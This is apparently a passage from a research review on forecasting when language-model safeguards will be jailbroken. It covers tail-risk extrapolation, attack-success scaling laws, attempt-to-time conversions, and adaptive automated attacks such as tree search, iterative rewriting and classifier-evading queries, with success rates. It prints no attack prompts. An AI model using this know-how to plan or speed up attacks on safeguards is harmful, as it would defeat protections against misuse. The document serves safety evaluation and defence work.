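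Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. Most of the tests instead used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the information, or would supply the key word within that sentence. This can be calculated in a single pass through the model. The probability leaves out every other wording of the same answer, so it is better for testing whether the tail is predictable than for measuring the actual danger.

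They then split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with what happened in the deployment set. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set and estimates the extremes from that curve. This method extrapolates from typical queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest.

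| Measure | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (a factor of 19) | 2.5 (a factor of 330) |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since the accurate 72% were each off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 on average, or a factor of about 2,500. Many of these errors would make no practical difference, because the probability of one exact sentence can be as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and a probability that small is still negligible after a thousandfold error.

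For safety, the direction of a forecast's error matters as well as its size, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

In the paper's introduction, 86% of the forecasts fall within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all combinations of evaluation and deployment sizes. The 86% covers one setting, in which the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the paper, describes the same setting. The 72% includes forecasts from evaluation sets of only 100 queries, which were worse. With 1,000 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, the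 average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.7, so a higher success rate in that setting is plausible. The 86% also comes from fewer forecasts, because 100,000 queries per substance allow only one split of that size. A developer with about 1,000 test queries could cite the 86%, but 72% is the better summary of the method.

#### Sampling real answers

A smaller experiment came closer to actual jailbreaking. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. If fewer than ten queries about a substance had produced any harmful answer, they sampled 500 answers per query instead. They used 10,000 queries, so the longest forecast ran from 100 queries to 10,000. They left out substances for which an early query had already worked at least half the time, since those didn't need a forecast.

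The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment set would be no worse than the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The logarithmic error is small partly because, with 500 samples, the lowest measurable probability above zero is 0.002, which leaves little room to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The absolute error is less clear, because the main text gives it as 0.172 and the appendix as 0.12.

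The most useful result for a developer is that the forecasts gave advance warning in 75% of cases where no evaluation query worked half the time but some deployment query did. Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecasts raised false alarms, so a developer can't tell how much to trust a warning.

Jones and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to plan attacks. A tester with a fixed budget can run many queries on a cheap model or fewer on a better one. Choosing by forecast identified the option with the higher worst-query risk 63% of the time, against 54% for always guessing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In these tests, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially the longer ones.

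### Where the line goes wrong

Jones and colleagues state three limitations. Their deployment sets were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluation sets, because they had to generate the larger sets to check their forecasts. They drew both sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the kind of query changes. And their simulated attackers did not adapt after a failed attempt, whereas real ones do.

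They expect that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is small, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested, so any bend in the tail could cause a larger forecasting error.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the method tends to predict too much risk even when the tail is straight. The fitting procedure treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they are on average, so the fitted line climbs too fast. With ten scores and a deployment set 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast matches the worst query expected from 4.6 times as many queries as the developer asked about. In the worked example, this would roughly double the forecast probability at 100,000 queries. The bias could explain at least part of the overestimation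 in the original tests, and a different fitting rule can remove the bias.

A far more dangerous error arises when the evaluation set lacks the kind of query that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A test of 44 usually contained none, and the line then described only the weaker attacks. When the researchers drew the evaluation set entirely from the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the forecast rose about four and a half times, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

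The same thing can happen with prompts that nobody designed for the purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts that moderation labels marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used the method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast from 44 prompts was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tried. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

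Those numbers overstate the problem for a careful developer, who would test more than 44 prompts and would not always face the worst deployment size. The first word of a reply is also a crude measure of harm. But forecasts from larger tests can still err in either direction. On a similar measure for one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer can't correct the forecast with a standard safety margin.

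Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the gap between the forecast from the first and the result on the second. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, the models from their first attempts no longer gave usable replies, but a gentler version of the training kept replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose launches attract jailbreakers.

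For a public launch, the main difficulty is that the evaluation set cannot include jailbreak techniques invented after the release. A developer can still include every known jailbreak, much as 0DIN runs its whole catalogue against each new model.

### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

Step 2 of the method takes a lot of computation. A query with p = 0.0001 produces one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, so measuring 1,000 such queries by brute force would take more than 10 million answers. Jones and colleagues avoided this by scoring a fixed sentence, and they suggested importance sampling as a better solution.

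Importance sampling draws answers from a second model that misbehaves more often than the original. To correct for the difference, it weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the second model's. Suppose the second model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's elicitation probability is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001, and a few hundred samples can be enough to estimate it.

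*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the alignment research organisation ARC, describes a 2024 study that had already compared such techniques on very small transformers, with one to four layers. The rare event was a single output token, roughly a word or part of one, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate from it. ARC acknowledged that one-token behaviours are unrealistic, since a simple filter could block them.

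*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to complete answers from models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. It samples answers from a version of each model whose internal activity has been adjusted so that it refuses less. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001. The method doesn't require guessing one harmful sentence in advance, because a separate AI judge can assess whatever the model writes.

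The more efficient measurements also showed that p depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to turn them into jailbreaks. The rewrites shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the riskiest rewrite raised it from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An evaluation set with only one version of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if the developer measures every p perfectly.

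Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the measured one, and they split the queries at random, so most of the unseen ones were rewrites of requests that the measured set also contained. The result supports their estimates of p but is little evidence about forecasts a hundred times further out.

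Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), further reduced the number of sampled answers needed for Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model. They blended the model with a version stripped of its refusals, measured how often various blends complied with a harmful request, and extrapolated the trend to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and did better than importance sampling. But the test measured only whether the method could tell requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered, so a method could do well by ranking requests correctly even if its probabilities were wrong.

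Other techniques handle much rarer events, but so far only in settings far removed from jailbreaking. Working with transformers as small as ARC's, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps, just as nine successive one-in-ten steps make a one-in-a-billion event. They found that the best method depends on which kind of error is worse, so a method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted methods from the physical sciences. According to the paper's conference summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study outputs expected once in a hundred trillion. Angell and colleagues note that these experiments measured the readability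 of a small story-writing model's texts and did not involve safety failures.

Most of these savings require the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which a developer has but an outside forecaster judging a closed model before its launch does not. Angell and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, whereas current attacks often run over many messages, and only models that do not reason at length before answering.

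Safety classifiers can also leave queries without a score. If a classifier blocks a query every time, the query's elicitation probability is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The Gumbel-tail method needs ten queries with some chance of success, and a test of a well-defended product may not contain that many. Better sampling can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, but it can't rank queries that never get through.

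*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that estimates the probability of severe behaviour without access to a model's internals. It also addresses a weakness in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts like those users send but is imprecise for very rare behaviours. A tester using RARETRAP still has to specify how likely each prompt is, and nobody knows those probabilities for prompts from the people who will attack a model on its first day.

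## Scaling laws for repeated attempts

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts how well the best of many prompts will work. Other researchers forecast how many harmful requests an attacker can get answered by trying each one repeatedly. They measure this with the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. If a tester tries each of 50 requests 100 times and gets a harmful answer to 20 of the requests, ASR@100 is 40%.

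ASR@N rises with N because only one of the N attempts has to succeed. If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N.

How quickly ASR@N rises depends on how much θ varies between requests. If every request had θ = 1%, ASR@100 would be 63% and ASR@1,000 would be almost 100%. If half the requests had θ = 10% and the other half 0.01%, ASR@100 would be about 50% and ASR@1,000 only about 55%, even though the average θ would be five times as high. A forecaster therefore needs to know the spread of θ as well as its average.

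### The Best-of-N curve

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how far ASR@N rises across 10,000 attempts. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent automatically varied versions of each to eight models. An automated judge flagged possible jailbreaks, which the researchers then checked by hand.

On GPT-4o, ASR@N was 50% at 100 attempts and 89% at 10,000. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 41% and 78%. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are now history, but later forecasting methods build on the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law:

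−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so a tester can fit it to a small number of attempts and extend it. The slope b was similar for many of the models, while a varied much more. Lines fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models that ended with a high success rate.

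A fitted curve applies only to the attack that produced it. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another known technique, the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the original attack alone would have greatly overestimated how many attempts an attacker using both would need.

### SABER: a forecast from 100 attempts

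In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain where a power law could come from. Their method, SABER, assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution across requests. This flexible family of distributions covers quantities between 0 and 1, and two positive parameters, α and β, set its shape.

The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N over this distribution:

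1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β)Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the formula simplifies to:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)

The hardest requests determine the exponent. After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests are those with θ below roughly 1/N. If θ follows a Beta distribution, the share of requests with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the share below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). A larger α means fewer nearly unbreakable requests and a faster rise in ASR@N. Feng and colleagues state at one point that a small α means fast growth, but this contradicts their own formulas and is probably a slip.

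A tester who has already measured ASR@n at some small number of attempts n doesn't need C. The same approximation holds at n:

1 − ASR@n ≈ C × n^(−α)

Dividing the formula for N by the formula for n cancels C and gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and the fitted α is 0.3. The share of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts is then 60%. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.50, so it falls to 30% at 1,000 attempts and 15% at 10,000. The forecasts are therefore 70% for ASR@1,000 and 85% for ASR@10,000.

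The result depends on α, which the tester has to estimate from the number of successes on each request:

| Attempts per request | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 85% | 90% |

The same formula also gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. With α = 0.3, breaking 95% of the requests would take about 400,000 attempts per request.

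A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. A real system may block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues allow for this by extending the model so that a share of requests has θ = 0. If 20% of the requests in the example were unbreakable and α were still 0.3 for the rest, the forecast at 10,000 attempts would drop from 85% to 70%. A test of 100 attempts per request can't distinguish between these forecasts, because a request with θ = 0 and one with θ = 0.0001 will usually both show 100 failures.

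### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests, using three automated attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then tried to predict it from a random 100 of those attempts.

SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract and the average of the twelve errors in its results table. The introduction gives 1.25, which doesn't match the table. The baseline method's average error was 12.04 points. It assumes that each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts is its true θ, so it treats any request that failed all 100 times as one that will never succeed.

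Half of the twelve cases were easy to forecast, because the true ASR@1,000 was above 97% and left little room for error. In the other six, SABER was still much more accurate, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points against the baseline's 17.3. Its worst forecast was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. That error would make the safeguards look stronger than they were, because it implies that 17.5% of requests remained unbroken, about one and a half times the true 11.4%.

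Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to forecast too low and have not found its cause. Low forecasts are more dangerous for a developer than high ones because they understate how much an attacker will achieve.

They also ran statistical tests of whether a Beta distribution fits the data. It passed in nine of the twelve cases, with α between 0.15 and 1.44. But a forecast for 1,000 attempts depends mostly on requests with θ near or below 0.001, and 100 attempts at such a request will usually all fail. A distribution can therefore fit the test data well and still be wrong about these requests.

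The number of requests matters as much as the number of attempts. A total of about 8,000 attempts can be spread over many requests or concentrated on a few. Designs are best compared when they use the whole total, and ten attempts at each of 80 requests would use only a tenth of it. In the paper's simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has 159 requests, too few for that design.

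Feng and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, ten times the number used for fitting, and neither target model was among the strongest of its time. The worked example forecasts 10,000 attempts from 100, which goes well beyond what they tested.

### Why two attacks can swap places

An attack that works better than another on the first attempt may work worse after many. Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack text, with the random variations that Hughes and colleagues had used, testing both on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR@1, but the random variations overtook it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random variations had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

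The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM's average θ was about 27%, but its α was only 0.16. It worked almost every time on some requests and almost never on others, so repeated attempts added little. The random variations had an average θ of about 15% and an α of 0.37. They rarely worked on the first attempt, but fewer requests were almost immune to them.

When a developer tests two models against the same attack, the model that refuses more often on the first attempt could be the weaker one after 1,000 attempts. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore mislead a forecaster about which model's safeguards will last longer against persistent attackers.

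### Polynomial or exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a power law doesn't always hold. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added adversarial text, which they call an injected prompt. Without the injection, or with a weak one, the unbroken share after k attempts fell polynomially, meaning as a power of k:

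1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν)

With a strong injection it fell much faster, because the formula gained an exponential term:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The safest requests determine which formula applies. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and they slow the attacker down indefinitely. If the attack has some minimum chance of success on even the safest request, μ is above zero and the unbroken share eventually collapses. Whether an attack counts as strong depends on the target model. Under attack, a model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the polynomial curve, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from it.

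A forecaster who chooses the wrong formula can be wrong by a wide margin. Take the earlier example, with 40% broken at 100 attempts and an exponent of 0.3, and suppose that even the safest request has about a 0.1% chance of breaking on each attempt (μ = 0.001):

| Attempts per request | Polynomial forecast | With the exponential term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 88% |
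| 10,000 | 85% | Over 99.99% |

Over the first 100 attempts, the exponential term reduces the unbroken share by only about 10%. In a test with 159 requests, a reduction this small is hard to distinguish from chance or from a slightly steeper power law. A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that a steep curve is exponential and predicting that nearly every request will soon break. That prediction will be wrong if a few requests are almost immune.

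#### A challenge to both formulas

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential phase may occur because the list of test requests is finite. Once an attacker has probably broken all but the hardest request, the unbroken share depends only on the chance that this request survives, which falls exponentially with repeated attempts. Biroli found that the exponential phase began later when he used more requests, as this explanation predicts. The explanation could also account for the difference Halder and colleagues saw between models, since an attacker would take longer to reach the last request on a stronger model.

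Biroli also disputes the power law. On small open-weight models, he found that the exponent kept growing, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. He instead assumes that request difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution does. If he is right, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to be too low at large N. That would explain why SABER's forecasts tended to be too low, and why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that broke most often.

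He then compared three methods on two Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The data for fitting came from 100 randomly altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to each version. The task was to forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions with one answer each. The typical errors were:

- a factor of 1.4 to 20 for a plain power law
- a factor of 1.3 to 2 for the Beta distribution that SABER uses
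- a factor of 1.05 to 1.2 for Biroli's own model

The ranges cover both models and three ways of deciding which answers were harmful. Biroli designed the winning model and ran the comparison, and most of his experiments used an attack that requires access to a model's internals. Still, the Beta forecasts were fairly accurate over a hundredfold increase in the number of versions, compared with a tenfold increase in attempts in SABER's own test. But they were fitted to 30,000 answers per request, compared with SABER's 100, so the result doesn't show how accurate a forecast from 100 attempts would be.

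The choice of judge may matter more than the choice of curve. On the same answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. When Biroli checked a sample by hand without seeing the labels, he agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The exponential phase began at around 100 attempts with the first judge but had not begun by 10,000 with the second. The same attack on the same model can therefore appear to follow either formula, depending on what the judge counts as harm.

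A third proposed shape is a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits this curve to four kinds of attack, which it compares by how much computing power the attacker uses. This is fairer than comparing them by number of attempts, because one attempt can use far more computing power than another.

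### Does a more capable model defeat human attackers?

So far the attack and the target have both been fixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) examines what happens when their abilities differ. Its first version covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and a later version over 600. The attacking models imitated human red-teamers, and the researchers measured ASR@25 on 50 HarmBench requests.

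Attackers' success rate rose along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as their capability increased relative to the target's. Attackers usually succeeded when they were much more capable than their targets and usually failed when they were much less capable. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's logit minus the target's.

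The law predicts that an attacker of fixed ability becomes less effective as models improve. To apply it to people, the researchers assumed a human MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and used a curve with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79:

logit(ASR@25) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Forecast ASR@25 for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

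There is only weak support for extending the law from models to people. If it does hold for people, human red-teaming will soon find very little, and launch-day jailbreaks by hobbyists should become rare.

The forecast is sensitive to the human score, which nobody measured. Against a target that scores 95%, increasing the assumed human score from 89.8% to 95% raises the forecast from 11% to 31%. A multiple-choice test is also a doubtful measure of the relevant skill. Someone who has spent years breaking chatbots may know little about the chemistry or law that MMLU-Pro covers and still be a better attacker than a professor who does well on it.

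*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* also lists among its limitations that people learn from one request to the next. A person who finds a weakness while working on one request will use it on the other 49. The study tried only four attack methods, and a model trained specifically to attack might do better than its general ability suggests. Four early Llama models did not fit the curve, so a target's benchmark score doesn't fully determine how well it resists attacks.

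The UK AI Security Institute's comparison, in which people wrote the attacks, found a much weaker link between capability and resistance than the law implies, although the institute used a different benchmark and the targets were agents. The law may be a better description of one language model arguing with another than of many people looking for a weakness in a particular product.

An attacker's ability can also improve. A person can have a capable model write the attacks, so the relevant gap is between the new model and the best attacker, human or AI, available on release day. If attacking models improve as fast as their targets, the law predicts no decline.

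### Why the share broken is not the time to the first break

ASR@N averages over requests, but the first public jailbreak needs only one success on one request. An attacker who wants a screenshot to post will look for the easiest request that counts as a jailbreak, so the hard requests that dominate ASR@N at large N are irrelevant.

Feng and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to compare the two. If an attacker picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt, each attempt succeeds with the average probability α/(α+β), and the probability of at least one success in N attempts is:

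P = 1 − (β/(α+β))^N

In the worked example, an α of 0.3 and an ASR@100 of 40% imply a β of about 23 and an average success probability of 1.3%. The attacker then has a 50% chance of a first success within 53 attempts and a 95% chance within about 230. Breaking 95% of the requests with the same attack on the same model takes about 400,000 attempts at each one.

Picking requests at random is also slower than necessary. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took to succeed, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. An attacker can therefore start on a new model with the requests that were easy on the last one.

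When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of the 159 requests once, with no alterations, it answered one of them (0.6%). An attacker who went through the list would therefore have had a harmful answer before trying any technique. Under the rules in the first section, that answer would not count as a jailbreak, so a forecast of the first jailbreak will be too early unless the forecaster removes such requests before estimating θ.

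A developer can also lower ASR@N without delaying the first break. Suppose a new classifier makes the hardest half of the requests unbreakable and doesn't affect the easiest ones. ASR@10,000 might fall by a third or more, but someone who starts with the easiest request would succeed as quickly as before.

ASR@N is better suited to forecasting a universal jailbreak, which has to work on most of a fixed set of requests. In the worked example, the attack succeeds on half of the requests after about 180 attempts at each. Whether that counts as one reusable technique depends on how many retries the definition allows. A list of 159 requests could take up to 29,000 messages, nearly all of them refused, and a developer that monitors accounts would have many chances to notice and block the attacker before they finished the list. The scaling laws don't account for this, because they assume that the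 safeguards are the same on the 10,000th attempt as on the first.

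## Do query-based forecasts predict the public date?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether query-based forecasts predict the public date. The methods in the last two sections forecast what happens after a given number of queries, and their designers checked the forecasts against larger batches of queries. None of the designers predicted a date before a launch and then compared it with the outcome. The reported forecasting errors were measured, but any conversion of the forecasts into hours or days is an inference.

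### Survival studies that count tries

Two studies from 2026 come closest because they treat jailbreaking as a time-to-event problem, but both measure time in tries. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful requests to three small open-weight models. He repeated each request word for word until the model complied, up to ten tries. After ten tries, Phi-3 Mini had still not complied with 48% of the requests, Llama 3.2 with 90% and Qwen 3 with 93%.

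On Phi-3 Mini, the hazard (the chance that a request breaks on the next try if it has held so far) fell as the tries went on. Topol interprets the early peak as a window in which the model's guardrails weaken. A simpler explanation is that requests differ in difficulty, so the easy ones break first and the hard ones remain. Each try was a separate single message, so earlier tries probably weren't in the model's context and couldn't have weakened its guardrails.

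*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many attack strategies someone must try before an AI agent first complies. It uses a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics, to estimate how much the language of the attack multiplies the risk of compliance at every step. A forecaster could fit the same kind of model to launches, with days as the unit of time and the developer in place of the language, but ten launches with usable dates are far too few.

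Jones and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a method closer to a calendar forecast. After release, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and use it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Live traffic includes real attackers, which would solve the problem of unrepresentative test queries, but the forecast would come too late to plan for launch day.

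### From attempts to hours

If a break takes N attempts on average, and attackers make r independent attempts a day, the average wait is N/r days. Query-based tests estimate N but contain no information about r.

The worked example of the Gumbel-tail method shows what difference this makes. The riskiest of its 1,000 test queries worked one time in 1,000, and a straight line predicted the rest. If that line holds from the safest queries to those that nearly always work, the average query has a 7.7 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer. Attackers making a million independent attempts a day could then expect one such answer after about 130,000 attempts, or three hours. They would find a prompt that works at least half the time only once in about 10¹¹ attempts, or 270 years.

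| What attackers need | Attempts | At 10,000 a day | At 1 million a day | At 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | 130,000 | 13 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| A prompt that works one time in ten | 6.6 million | 1.8 years | 6.6 days | 1.6 hours |
| A prompt that works half the time | 10¹¹ | 27,000 years | 270 years | 2.7 years |

With the same model and attackers, the wait for a reliable prompt is about 750,000 times as long as the wait for one harmful answer. The result in the top row is enough for a screenshot, while the result in the middle row is closer to the cybersecurity question from the first section.

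The 270-year estimate is useless as a prediction, because experts have built reliable jailbreaks of well-defended models within hours. The calculation assumes that attackers draw prompts at random and learn nothing from the results. When real attackers find a prompt that works one time in 20, they keep it and improve it.

Public contests give some idea of r. Anthropic's demonstration in February 2025 drew at least 43,000 chats a day, and the month-long contest on AI agents drew about 60,000 a day. At those rates, the first harmful answer in the example would come after two to three days.

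Software can go much faster. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which used 660,000 queries, costing $330, to break the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 queries, costing $210, to break GPT-5's input classifier. At those prices a million queries cost between about $260 and $500, so a single attacker could afford the whole volume assumed above if the developer did not intervene.

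The rate of attempts also changes over time. It is probably highest in the first hours after a launch, when people are most curious, so a forecaster who uses a daily average will tend to predict the first break too late.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The forecasting methods do not account for attackers who adapt each attempt based on how earlier ones failed. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, Feng and colleagues treat attempts as independent, and Biroli notes that his model does not describe attacks that refine a prompt step by step. Ignoring adaptation will usually make the forecast date too late.

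In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how large the effect can be by attacking 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

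These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also tested individual defences from research papers, whereas a commercial model may have several layers of defence and a team that bans accounts. Even so, a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a model's safeguards will last.

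The UK institute's automated attack learns from whether the safeguards flag each query. It needed fewer than a million queries to produce a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, while drawing prompts at random in the worked example takes about 10¹¹ queries to find one prompt that works half the time. That example describes an invented system, so the ratio of more than 100,000 is only illustrative. Davies and colleagues also spent months developing the method before running it. An attacker who already has such a method on launch day can skip those months.

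*GPT-5s Are Alive* provides further evidence from a test of GPT-5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time on one try and 56.8% of the time within ten. Ten independent tries at 6% each would succeed at least once 46% of the time, or less if some targets were harder than others. So the tries were not independent repeats. Either later tries built on earlier ones, or the ten attacks exploited different weaknesses.

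### The automated study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares adaptive and static attacks on two recent models. An open-weight model without refusal training wrote attacks for 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Two of the four attack families rewrite a prompt based on the target's responses, a third rewords the request persuasively without using that feedback, and the fourth applies fixed disguises. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least two of three judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

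| Attack family | Adapts? | Successes on Opus 4.8 | Successes on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 901 of 7,826 (11.5%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.1%) |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Yes | 347 of 4,346 (8.0%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.3%) |
| Persuasion (PAP) | No | 287 of 7,826 (3.7%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.5%) |
| Fixed disguises (h4rm3l) | No | 85 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 21 of 46,956 (under 0.1%) |

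The two adaptive families produced 77% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 91% of those against Fable 5. The fixed disguises, which include some of the best-known old tricks, succeeded 0.2% of the time or less, so a developer who tested only those could have forecast a long wait.

The percentages exaggerate the gap because "attempt" means different things in different rows. Franco counted each of six disguises as a separate attempt, while one adaptive attempt could involve dozens of messages. The disguises worked on at most 1.1% of the 7,826 requests to Opus 4.8. The tree search therefore did at least ten times as well as the disguises when measured by request, compared with 64 times when measured by attempt. A forecaster who converts these rates into hours has to count messages rather than attempts.

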